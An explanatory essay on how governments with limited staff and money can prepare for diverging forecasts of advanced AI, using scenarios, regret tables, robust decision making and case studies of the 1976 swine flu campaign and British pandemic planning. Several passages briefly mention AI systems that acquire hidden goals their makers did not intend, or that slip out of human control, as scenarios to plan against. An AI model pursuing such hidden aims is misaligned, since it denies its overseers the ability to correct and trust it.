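# How governments with limited capacity can act on long-run forecasts that diverge

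## Branching forecasts and the capacity to respond

Governments rely on long-run forecasts when the benefits of a decision will take years to appear. They estimate the number of pensioners before they set pension ages, and the demand for electricity before they license power stations. Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that could do most of the intellectual work people now do for pay, give them a much weaker basis for decisions. Some specialists expect such systems within a year or so, others around the middle of the century, and others think progress may stall first. Most of these forecasts will be wrong about whether such systems arrive, or years off about when. A government has enough staff and money to prepare properly for only a few of these futures, and it has to choose while the forecasters still disagree.

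A finance ministry official in a mid-sized country who must recommend this year what to spend on preparing for advanced AI might have four reports to work from. The newest, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It forecasts that in 2027 automated researchers will become good enough for a company to prefer them to the best human team in the world, provided nobody deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel surveyed half a year earlier about a somewhat lower bar, AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance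 that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, with 2050 as the middle date if so. RAND (2025), an American policy research organisation working with the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found 2030 to 2040 a plausible window for advanced AI, or possibly earlier. The OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on economic policy, considered four paths for AI progress in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) and judged each plausible: progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate.

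Different definitions do not explain the gap between the forecasts, since the group with the earliest date also used the stricter definition. The official also has little time to think about it. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a policy-writing competition whose organisers had in mind a reader with 15 minutes to read the brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation.

### Terms

A forecast, such as the panel's 2050, states how likely something is or when it will happen. A scenario describes one possible future in detail without claiming that it is likely. For example, *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario called Plateau, in which good training data run short and AI settles into narrow uses. Forecasts can be scored against events, but events cannot refute Plateau because it is not a prediction.

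Deep uncertainty exists when informed people cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, or on the full list of outcomes. A town with a century of flood records faces ordinary risk, because the records limit how far its engineers can disagree about the height of a once-in-a-hundred-years flood. An economy in which software does most office work is a case of deep uncertainty, because nobody has records of one.

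A mistimed forecast is right about what happens and wrong about when. One example is *AI 2027*, a scenario to which the AI Futures Project attached dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked its first year and found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. At 65%, an event forecast for two years ahead arrives after about three. Forecasts can also be too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that hardly anyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too much.

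A forecast can be wrong about what happens or about when it happens, and each error causes a ministry different problems. Suppose a ministry sets up retraining for accountants because a forecaster expects AI to replace them by 2028. If AI replaces translators and call-centre staff instead, the ministry has prepared to help the wrong people, and waiting will not fix that. If AI replaces accountants in 2033, the plan was sound, but it helps them only if the scheme has kept its budget, its trainers and its minister's interest through five years without trainees. If the layoffs come in 2027, the accountants lose their jobs before the scheme opens.

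Response capacity is the staff, money, legal powers and senior attention a government can put to a new problem. The retraining scheme, for example, needs trainers, a budget line, a legal entitlement to support and a minister willing to argue for it. Hedging is spending to prepare for several futures, knowing that most of them will not occur. The ministry hedges if it pays both for retraining and for protecting hospitals against AI-run cyberattacks. A no-regret measure is worth its cost whichever future arrives. Backing up hospital records comes close, since the risk of fire and ordinary crime already justifies it.

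Regret is the difference between the result a government gets and the result that the best choice would have given in the future that occurred. Suppose the scheme costs €100 million and would prevent €400 million of losses if the layoffs come. A ministry that builds it and sees no layoffs has a regret of €100 million. A ministry that skips it and sees the layoffs loses €400 million when it could have spent €100 million, so its regret is €300 million. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until the government knows more. If the layoffs have a 30% chance, doing nothing costs €120 million on average, so building now for €100 million is better. But if the ministry could wait until the outcome was clear and still build in time, its expected cost would fall to €30 million. It should therefore pay up to €70 million to keep that option, for instance by employing a small team with a finished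 plan.

Whether a government can build a response in time depends on its signposts, triggers, warning time and lead time. A signpost is a quantity the government watches because it shows which future is arriving. A ministry might follow vacancies for junior accountants, for example. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which the government takes an action it agreed on beforehand, such as opening a training scheme once vacancies have fallen by a third in a year. Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of a consequence and the consequence itself. Lead time is the time the government needs to make a response ready. If layoffs follow the fall in vacancies by 14 months, and the ministry needs 20 months to hire trainers and pass the funding, the scheme opens six months late even though the signpost worked.

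### How the futures multiply

Whether office jobs disappear depends on how capable AI becomes, whether firms trust it, who may use it and at what price, and other uncertainties. Each one at least doubles the number of possible futures. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 futures, and three possible arrival dates for each future give 96.

The same multiplication lowers the odds of forecasting a whole path correctly. A forecaster with a 70% chance of being right at each of five successive branch points has about a 17% chance (0.7 to the fifth power) of getting the whole path right. For even odds, the forecaster would have to be right 87% of the time at every branch. If the forecaster must also choose among three possible dates and picks the right one half the time, the chance of getting both the path and the date right falls to about 8%.

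A path of five branches, each forecast with 70% accuracy, has only a 17% chance of being right throughout, but it may still be the best single guess available. If the forecaster is as accurate after a miss as before it, each of the five paths that differ by one wrong turn has a 7% chance. Together those five have a 36% chance, so the forecaster gets at least four of the five branches right slightly more than half the time. How useful the forecast is to a government depends on how much of the path its plan needs. A measure that needs only one branch to go as forecast, such as cyberattacks becoming common, has a 70% chance of being useful, while a plan that needs all five has a 17% chance.

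### How the UK got from 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the British government's chief scientific adviser, faced this problem in 2023, when it wrote scenarios for that November's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method. Working with more than 70 experts, the team began with 27 uncertainties, which would have produced over 134 million futures if each had only two possible outcomes. The team grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It chose two plausible extremes for each in 2030, which gave 32 combinations. It then tested each extreme against every other and removed the combinations that looked implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted to find the five that were diverse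 and interesting enough.

The cut from 32 futures to 13 was a judgement about what could happen, but the cut from 13 to five was made only to keep the set manageable. It dropped eight futures that had passed the test of coherence, and the real future may be one of them or a mix of several. GO-Science warned that it had worked quickly and might have missed evidence. The public did not see the scenarios until April 2025.

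GO-Science published the new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, now treating job losses separately from the spread of AI. That allows 15,625 combinations, from which GO-Science again presents five scenarios. In Slow Burn, progress slows, organisations give AI little autonomy, and job losses stay within certain sectors and roles. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with proprietary ones, which spreads both the economic gains and malicious use. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030, people stay in charge of most tasks, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI reaches the same ability, but firms use it to replace staff, unemployment rises to recession levels, and the profits go largely abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms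 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, the United States and China race each other, and the leading systems have acquired hidden goals that their makers did not intend.

The middle of that list is difficult for the finance ministry official because Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other. Even with a perfect forecast of when AI matches a remote worker, the ministry would not know which level of unemployment to plan for.

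GO-Science treated the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work. It asks departments to work out how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, where their present plans would fail, and what they would have to measure to know which scenario was approaching. They should also look for actions that recur across several scenarios. GO-Science suggests choosing a preferred future and working backwards from it to the present, and testing unexpected shocks. A department can do all of this, and even calculate its regret in each scenario, without probabilities, but it needs them to calculate how much to spend on one scenario rather than another. The 2025 edition named reducing bias in AI, improving skills, and strengthening international collaboration as "low regret" areas, but these are so broad that a department would still have to decide what to buy.

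In practice, users narrow the set of scenarios again. The Department of Health and Social Care used three of the five and left out the two in which progress slows, reasoning that its question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it is also a forecast that progress will not slow, and the department did not give it a probability.

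The scenarios also go out of date quickly. The lowest capability score in the 2026 edition represents systems substantially better than today's, and GO-Science changed the old scenario AI Disappoints to Slow Burn because it no longer thought a conclusive disappointment likely. Five months after publication, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that something like the AI ability in Take-Off, GO-Science's most extreme scenario, would arrive at least a year earlier than in the scenario.

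### What preparation uses up

Preparing for all five scenarios, and for the eight that the experts voted out, would strain a government with limited capacity because each requires different preparations. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) drew lessons for the US government from an exercise about a biological threat, including the need to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities, improve biological surveillance and early warning, and do more intelligence and counterintelligence work. In Two Moonshots, another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, a leading American company claims to have reached human-level AI and asks for government support. Participants wanted officials able to understand the most advanced AI at home and abroad, and a framework for dealing with the companies. The two lists overlap a little, mostly in intelligence. IFP, an American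 think tank, made 23 recommendations for a single future, in which AI takes over AI research.

Part of this capacity is money, and a surveillance network needs it every year whether or not an outbreak comes. Staff are harder to find at short notice. Participants in Two Moonshots had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true, which takes people who could also work for the companies making the claims. New legal powers need parliamentary time, usually well before anyone can show that the powers are necessary. Senior decision-makers' time is the scarcest of the four, and even a first step requires it. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, 2025), which gave the 2030 to 2040 window, proposes that the European Union commission an expert report, ideally within six months. For this one report, the proposal calls for senior political support to move quickly through the institutions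 and a dedicated event at the European Council, where heads of government meet.

### Four views and four questions

One view is that a government should act on a single forecast, either the most credible or the most dangerous, and prepare for it thoroughly. Lifland and colleagues reason this way when they conclude from the dates they forecast that it is urgent to pause or markedly slow AI development. The policy writer Anton Leicht complains in *Powerless Predictions* that almost nobody turns detailed predictions into policy.

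Others recommend planning for many possible futures and choosing measures that work across them. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* sets out twenty such options for Europe and argues that betting heavily on one outcome leaves a government unprepared for the rest.

A government could also build general capacity and decide later. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating now while they strengthen their ability to act.

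The most sparing view is that a government should prepare only for consequences it can observe early, and leave the others until signs appear.

The choice between them depends largely on four questions of evidence. The first is how well forecasters can predict dates and kinds of event, because the better they are, the less risky it is to follow a single forecast. The second is how much a government can attend to at once. If ministers can drive only a handful of serious efforts, most of a plan for ten futures will never be carried out. The third is how much money and effort hedging takes, including upkeep and the work it displaces. The fourth is whether warning signs come early enough, and whether governments act on them when they do. Winter and Bullock doubt that anyone can wait for certainty, because they think the chance for a proportionate response will probably have gone by the time the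 risks are unmistakable.

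## Acting on the single most credible or most dangerous forecast

A government that concentrates on one forecast often has to choose between the most credible and the most dangerous. A finance ministry official might think AI will most likely spread through offices over fifteen years, but that the most dangerous possibility is that it replaces a large share of clerical staff within two.

The best practical reason for concentrating on one forecast is that a partial response may achieve almost nothing. A retraining scheme that has trainers but no money for trainees' living costs will train hardly anyone. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing an AI system already in use, against a set of imagined AI crises. In some crises where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 capabilities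 had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. The ratings are weak evidence, since the researchers made them themselves and rated each capability at most twice, and Mengesha and colleagues argue against planning around one scenario. But if the ratings are roughly right, a ministry that divides its staff among four crises could end up unable to respond effectively to any of them.

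A single plan is also easier to run, because one minister can answer for it and officials know what to buy. It may also help in futures it wasn't designed for. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), writing for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, think that preparing for a hard scenario often yields tools that work well in easier ones.

### The asymmetry of costs

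The usual argument for preparing for the most dangerous forecast is that being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. In Sarma and colleagues' description, if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators will improvise, and better organised countries will pull ahead. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that began in the 2020s has merely paid early for technical staff, monitoring and the ability to test AI systems, all of which it would have wanted anyway.

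If a dangerous future has probability p and would cause a loss L, and spending C on preparation would prevent the whole loss, then preparing is worthwhile whenever p × L is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. For the €100 million retraining scheme, with €400 million of losses at stake, the threshold is 25%. If the losses were €40 billion, it would be 0.25%. At that threshold, an official who puts the chance of early mass layoffs at 5% and a colleague who puts it at 50% would both build the scheme, without having to settle their disagreement about the forecast. Defence ministries already work this way. As Sarma and colleagues point out, military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is.

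Sarma and colleagues also give the case against acting. Money and staff spent on a speculative future are unavailable for present problems. Rules written too early can favour big companies that can afford the paperwork, discourage the free release of models, and hamper people who use AI for defence. They can also put researchers off projects, and nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. These harms arrive late and are spread across many people, so officials tend to set C in the formula too low. The preparation may also fail. If the retraining scheme prevents only half the losses, the threshold doubles to 50%.

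A more basic objection is that the argument can justify almost any spending, because the probability needed to justify it falls towards zero as the imagined loss grows. Against a loss of €4 trillion, spending €100 million is justified at a probability of one in 40,000, and few people could show that a catastrophe is less likely than that. An AI-designed pathogen and an AI-run attack on the power grid both pass this test. If the ministry has staff for only one of them, the official has to compare how much harm those staff would prevent in each case, which requires the probabilities that the argument seemed to make unnecessary.

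The American "one percent doctrine" was an extreme form of acting on the most dangerous forecast. Officials treated a 1% chance that a threat was real as a certainty, and *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) links the doctrine to the fixation on Iraq's weapons programmes. Preparing for the worst case can also make other bad outcomes more likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planners who feared one put missiles on hair-trigger alert, which raised the risk of an accidental launch.

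Sarma and colleagues generally recommend measures that would be useful in many scenarios. They make an exception for security against dangerous capabilities, such as a model that could help someone design a pathogen. There they recommend that governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building the ability to test models too early is a much smaller mistake than lacking it when it is needed. The asymmetry argument is strongest here, since a testing team restricts nobody until it finds something and its staff remain useful if the danger comes late.

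Planning only for the earliest date can also rule out measures that take longer to prepare. Some heads of leading AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they propose might not be ready by then. A testing institute that starts now and needs four years to hire its staff would reach full strength around the end of 2030. A ministry that plans only for 2028 would have no reason to found it and would spend on whatever it could finish in time. If 2028 then passes without human-level AI, the ministry will lack an institute that would have been useful in 2033.

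### Bets on narrow predictions

Leicht also recommends concentrating effort, but his advice is for organisations that try to influence AI policy. He thinks they can get little done except in short periods after an event such as the first major misuse of AI or the first job losses that the public notices. An organisation can use such a period only if it has prepared for it, and each kind of event requires different preparation. An organisation that expects job losses would ally itself with unions and draft measures for displaced workers. If it took up the cause only after the layoffs, politicians would see it as opportunistic.

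Leicht concludes that each organisation should choose one narrow prediction and build its hiring, alliances and reputation around it. If the prediction is wrong, the organisation becomes nearly obsolete. He accepts this because others will have bet on other futures, and he expects donors and public attention to keep the full range of predictions covered. He fears that if everybody hedges, every organisation will be only moderately prepared, and established groups such as unions or the national security establishment will lead the debate when a crisis comes.

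His argument depends on there being many organisations. A think tank that prepared for mass unemployment can close if the crisis turns out to be a cyberattack, and its donors can support one that prepared for cyberattacks. Citizens cannot switch to another finance ministry if theirs prepared for the wrong crisis. They bear the loss from a decision they did not make, and no other organisation has the staff and legal powers that their government failed to build.

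A government could try to spread its bets internally by assigning each department a different forecast to prepare for. Britain had a similar arrangement, in which one department led preparations for each type of emergency. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that the Treasury planned only for the financial and economic emergencies it led, so it had no economic strategy for a pandemic, which was the health department's responsibility. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, recommended abolishing the arrangement for emergencies that affect the whole of society. AI could well cause such emergencies, since a wave of layoffs would affect the tax authority, the benefits office and the courts within months.

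Separate governments don't reliably choose different strategies either. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy and could each have written a different pandemic strategy, but all three adopted the British government's. Mark Drakeford, then first minister of Wales, told the inquiry that for some purposes it was sensible for Wales to rely on the British government's expertise and capacity in assessing risks. That was probably true for a small administration, but it means that the governments with the least capacity are the most likely to copy another government's strategy, and if that strategy is wrong, it fails for all of them. Leicht sees the same danger among policy organisations and warns against coordination that leads them all to similar decisions.

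The timing he advises does suit a government. A ministry can draft a bill and agree it with unions and employers before the layoffs, and doing so for one future takes up only a few officials. It could also pay a university to maintain a plan for a future it has stopped preparing for, although it would still need its own staff and powers to carry the plan out.

### Using one future as a test

A government can also use a single scenario to test a policy without committing its budget to that scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a proposal write out a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everybody has already done whatever best serves their interests. A scenario involving a treaty fails the second test if it ignores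 that the countries signing it would look for ways out. An author who cannot write a plausible scenario should worry about the proposal, but writing one only meets a minimum standard.

One of the group's examples applies to the finance ministry's retraining scheme. Governments retrained workers in earlier waves of automation, and people moved into the new jobs that the technology created. But if AI can do all office work, the accountants might retrain as electricians. The scenario writer then has to say how many electricians the country needs, how long AI researchers would take to make robots that can do wiring, and what companies would charge for those robots. The group concludes that retraining is a bad answer to that kind of AI. The scheme might still work if AI replaces accountants and little else, so the official now knows which future it depends on.

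Another example is a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. The group considers such a law in its *AI 2027* scenario, where a leading American company must decide whether to keep using a powerful system that may not share its makers' aims, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does not affect the decision. The group concedes that people who worry mainly about criminals misusing AI could fairly answer that courts would still be working in the future they expect, and that the law would do some good there. The two sides then have to discuss how likely each future is.

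The method also changed the group's own plans. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, its members realised that each country would need technology to check on the other, and that much of it did not exist. They then added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the scenario.

The group admits that scenarios have several drawbacks. A scenario follows one path, so readers cannot tell which parts the writers are sure of, and debate can get stuck on details that do not matter. It also takes longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for an official with 15 minutes. Being concrete may make writers more confident even though they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. The group thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring, which means judging everything else by the scenario one has written. People tend to think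 an event more probable once they have imagined it in detail.

Montgomery and Nelson describe readers making the same error, often finding a longer, more vivid scenario more believable although every added event makes it less probable. They think planners are more likely to anchor when they work from a single scenario, though decision-makers who have several often fix on one anyway. To counter this, the AI Futures Project recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points and favouring policies that would work in many of them, which already moves away from relying on a single forecast. For an official with little time, the group's more useful advice may be that even a one-page scenario is better than none.

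### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one soldier died after going on an overnight hike while ill. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the cases, including his. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), a study written for the US health secretary, reconstructs what followed. The virus resembled the one specialists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 would have had antibodies to it, and some leading specialists believed pandemics came about once a decade, so one was nearly due. But by early March investigators had found one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 infected recruits, all in the same camp, and no sign that the virus was passing between people anywhere else in the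 world.

The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, and they needed a decision within about two weeks to have enough by the next winter. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures at the meeting. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum that called a widespread outbreak a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating 213 million people in three months. His objections to doing nothing included the asymmetry argument that the administration could tolerate unnecessary health spending better than unnecessary illness and death. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews had asked how likely a pandemic was and was told that the probability was unknown. He later explained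 that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough reason to act if there was time.

By then nobody was discussing how small the probability might be. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some advisers had in mind a 2% chance that the virus would spread and, separately, a 2% chance that it would be as severe as in 1918, which together make one chance in 2,500. A one-in-2,500 chance of a million deaths amounts to 400 expected deaths. The campaign's budget was $135 million, or about $340,000 per expected death if the vaccine had prevented them all. An official could therefore have defended the campaign even at odds too low to alarm any adviser.

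President Gerald Ford announced the campaign in March. Vaccination began late, on 1 October, because officials had struggled to settle children's doses and who would pay if the vaccine injured people. On 16 December, officials suspended the campaign to examine evidence that the vaccine could cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and sometimes fatal condition. The epidemic never came, and mass vaccination never resumed. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, about a fifth of the number Sencer had proposed.

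Concentrating on one forecast had some benefits. The campaign reached twice as many people as any earlier American flu season had. It also left the country with a better system for tracking disease, which officials used to find the side effect, and gave flu specialists the prospect of a permanent vaccination programme for people at high risk. But the people the vaccine paralysed got no protection in return, because there was no epidemic, and Neustadt and Fineberg record that public health authorities steadily lost credibility. The campaign also hindered protection against an ordinary flu. When a strain called A/Victoria broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the only vaccine against it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine, which the government was holding back. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to release both or neither, and after much debate he released them for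 people at high risk.

The faults on Neustadt and Fineberg's list that are most relevant here are that officials decided more than they had to and did not prepare to reconsider. The egg deadline forced them to decide whether to make vaccine, but not whether to inject it. At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked how far the disease and the preparations would have to go, or fail to go, before the government should stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody specified such a trigger.

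The CDC's staff had reasons to reject a stockpile. The vaccine took two weeks to work, flu could cross the country by air in less, and clinics were slow. If they were right, a warning would have come too late to vaccinate people in time, and waiting would have been a mistake. But the campaign that officials chose did not begin until October, so it would also have been too late for an early autumn epidemic. Stockpiling would have saved little money, since about $100 million of the $134 million that Sencer first estimated was for the vaccine itself, but it would have spared people an injection that could not be undone. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, explained the White House's view as "why decide twice?", because the president already had plenty of decisions to make. The decision that mattered in this case was the second one, whether to use the vaccine, but leaders with little attention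 to spare are tempted to make one big commitment instead.

### Britain's plan for influenza

British officials had a much better forecast to concentrate on. From 2005 until just before COVID-19, their risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. They put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. Influenza was both the most credible and the most dangerous pandemic on their list. Hallett accepts that it was, and remains, the biggest predictable pandemic threat, but she concluded that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic."

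UK officials had described only two outbreak scenarios in detail. In the 2019 assessment, these were a flu pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of another new infectious disease that would kill 200. They modelled the smaller outbreak on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and did not spread easily enough to become a pandemic. No department therefore had to plan for a coronavirus that could cause a pandemic. COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, a toll between those of the two scenarios.

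The work on flu produced a national strategy, published in 2011. Hallett found nothing wrong with its aims, which were to limit the harm to health, society and the economy and to keep the public's trust. Its planners believed it would also work for other respiratory diseases, and summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Sarma and colleagues express the same hope about hard scenarios. Flu was the harder case by number of deaths alone, but the preparation still did not carry over. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die, or 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. The planners thought they almost certainly could not contain a new virus, so they prepared to cope with the sick and the dead. They did not build a system to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them on a large scale, although health officials did this routinely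 in small outbreaks of rare, dangerous diseases. Nor had they worked out when a lockdown might be justified or what it would cost.

When COVID-19 arrived, ministers largely abandoned the strategy and improvised. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that planning to cope with a pandemic instead of stopping it was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. Hancock had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months and had reason to blame the doctrine he inherited, and Hallett includes him among those responsible. But he is probably right that the plan would have failed in a flu pandemic too. Its planners wanted to be able to cope with up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Anyone who had worked through that scenario would have had to explain why a prime minister who saw those three weeks coming would keep schools and offices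 open. Planners might have found the flaw by examining their one chosen scenario more closely, without adding a second.

Other failures came from planning too narrowly. A review of the response to the mild flu pandemic of 2009 warned that people could mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. British scientists had called coronaviruses a "clear and present danger", yet nobody revised the 2011 strategy after the MERS coronavirus caused a major outbreak in South Korean hospitals in 2015. In 2018 and 2019 officials noted that the strategy needed a "refresh", by which they meant small updates. American emergency planners focused on terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the federal government's 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from those scenarios.

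Hallett recommends that governments assess a wider range of scenarios and give less weight to how likely each one is, but she does not ask them to be fully ready for everything. She warns that a false alarm can do more damage than an outbreak, and wants ministers to avoid both complacency and overreaction. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, had told the inquiry that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken too many resources, and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity". Hallett still recommended the wider range, and left it to elected politicians to decide what resources to give it.

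## Preparing for many futures at once

If British planners had followed Hallett's advice before 2020, they would have had a pandemic coronavirus on their list as well as influenza. They would still have had to decide what to buy, because considering more futures does not increase a government's budget. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), written at RAND, sets out a way to choose called robust decision making. It starts from the view that any one story about the distant future, or any handful of stories, is bound to be wrong. A policy that is best for one expected future may fail badly in others, so planners using this method look for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well in most futures compared with the alternatives.

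### Finding where a plan fails

Analysts first agree on four things with the people who have a stake in the decision: what the government could do, what it cannot control, how the two combine to produce results, and how to judge those results. The finance ministry could set up retraining, speed up unemployment payments or do nothing. It cannot control how capable AI becomes or how quickly firms adopt it. The finance minister may judge the results by public debt and the labour minister by unemployment. The analysts keep both measures because people who want different things can sometimes agree on a policy.

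They then write a computer program that calculates how any option would turn out in any future. Lempert and colleagues want the program to be able to generate hundreds to millions of different futures, whereas an engineer wants a model of an aircraft to behave like the aircraft. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters, because analysts can remove the impossible ones later.

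The analysts use the program to calculate each option's regret in each future, then pick an option whose regret is small in nearly all of them. The computer searches for the futures in which that option does worst, and people judge whether those futures are believable and what they have in common. If the weakness looks real, the analysts redesign the option and search again. They end up with a plan and a short list of futures in which it fails. They need probabilities only at this point, to work out how likely the listed futures would have to be before another plan became the better choice.

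Lempert and colleagues used the method to study how fast governments should cut pollution in the 21st century while poor countries grow richer. Their model divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. No fixed policy, from carrying on as before to a crash effort, did well in enough futures. A policy called No Increase, which held emissions per unit of output constant after 2010, looked robust at first. The computer then searched from 500 random starting points for the future in which No Increase had the highest regret. In that future, the environment could absorb a great deal of pollution, but cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past. The policy therefore wrecked the South's economy to prevent harm that would not have occurred.

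The researchers responded with Safety Valve, which kept the target but let governments miss it if the cost went above 1% of output. It failed worst in a future with a fragile environment, where pollution grew unchecked and repeated epidemics devastated the South. Across 2,278 futures, Safety Valve had high regret in 51, where the best alternative was to enforce looser targets whatever they cost. Lempert and colleagues calculated that governments should switch to that alternative only if they thought each of the 51 futures nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which gives the 51 a combined chance of about 18%. RAND colleagues playing interested parties then suggested possible surprises. Allowing for one of these, a sudden technological advance, lowered the switching point to about 12%.

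The method's main attraction for a divided government is that people who could never agree on probabilities for 2,278 futures might still agree on whether a particular 51 have a chance above or below 18%. The example does not settle anything about pollution, because the model left out factors such as education and the researchers offered it as a demonstration, without policy recommendations. They also admitted that a better process would probably have turned up surprises that would make Safety Valve fail.

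Planners have since used the method on real decisions. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes how it helped seven American states look for ways to make the Colorado River basin less vulnerable to water shortages. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still recommends it for climate policy, where he thinks relying on predictions can be dangerous.

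Water planners may not know how much rain will fall, but they understand fairly well how water moves through a river and its reservoirs. The finance ministry lacks this advantage because nobody has a comparable model of an economy in which software does most office work. Analysts can vary the model's assumptions along with everything else, as Lempert and colleagues recommend, but the failures they find will depend heavily on what the model's programmers could imagine.

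Not every government wants a robust policy, meaning one that is tolerable in every future. Lempert and colleagues accept that leaders dissatisfied with their country's position may care more about the few futures with huge gains than about the many in which the country would only keep that position. A poor country that sees AI as its one chance to overtake richer ones could reasonably reject a robust policy.

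### A regret table for the finance ministry

An official without a computer model can do a small version of this on paper. Suppose AI might replace office workers slowly, steadily or fast. The ministry could wait. It could build a capability useful in all three futures, such as a benefits office able to start paying large numbers of newly unemployed people within weeks. Or it could prepare fully for the fast future by opening and staffing retraining centres in advance. The table gives invented losses in millions of euros, with the regret in brackets. The losses include both the ministry's spending and the damage it fails to prevent.

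| Option | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 (0) | 30 (15) | 100 (80) | 80 |
| Shared capability | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 55 (35) | 35 |
| Full preparation for the fast future | 40 (40) | 35 (20) | 20 (0) | 40 |

The smallest possible loss is 0 in the slow future, 15 in the steady one and 20 in the fast one. An option's regret in each future is its loss minus the smallest possible loss in that future. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician L. J. Savage proposed around 1950, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the shared capability, whose largest regret is 35, compared with 40 for full preparation and 80 for waiting.

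The rule is easy to confuse with maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the two agree only in special cases. The options' worst losses in the table are 100, 55 and 40, so an official using maximin would prepare fully for the fast future. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic".

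Neither rule requires probabilities, but the official can use the table to see how much they matter. Let p be the chance of the fast future, and suppose the other two are equally likely. The shared capability then loses 12.5 + 42.5p on average and full preparation loses 37.5 − 17.5p. These are equal when 60p = 25, so full preparation is better when p is above about 42%. The split between slow and steady makes little difference. The threshold is 36% if steady is the only alternative to the fast future, and 46% if slow is.

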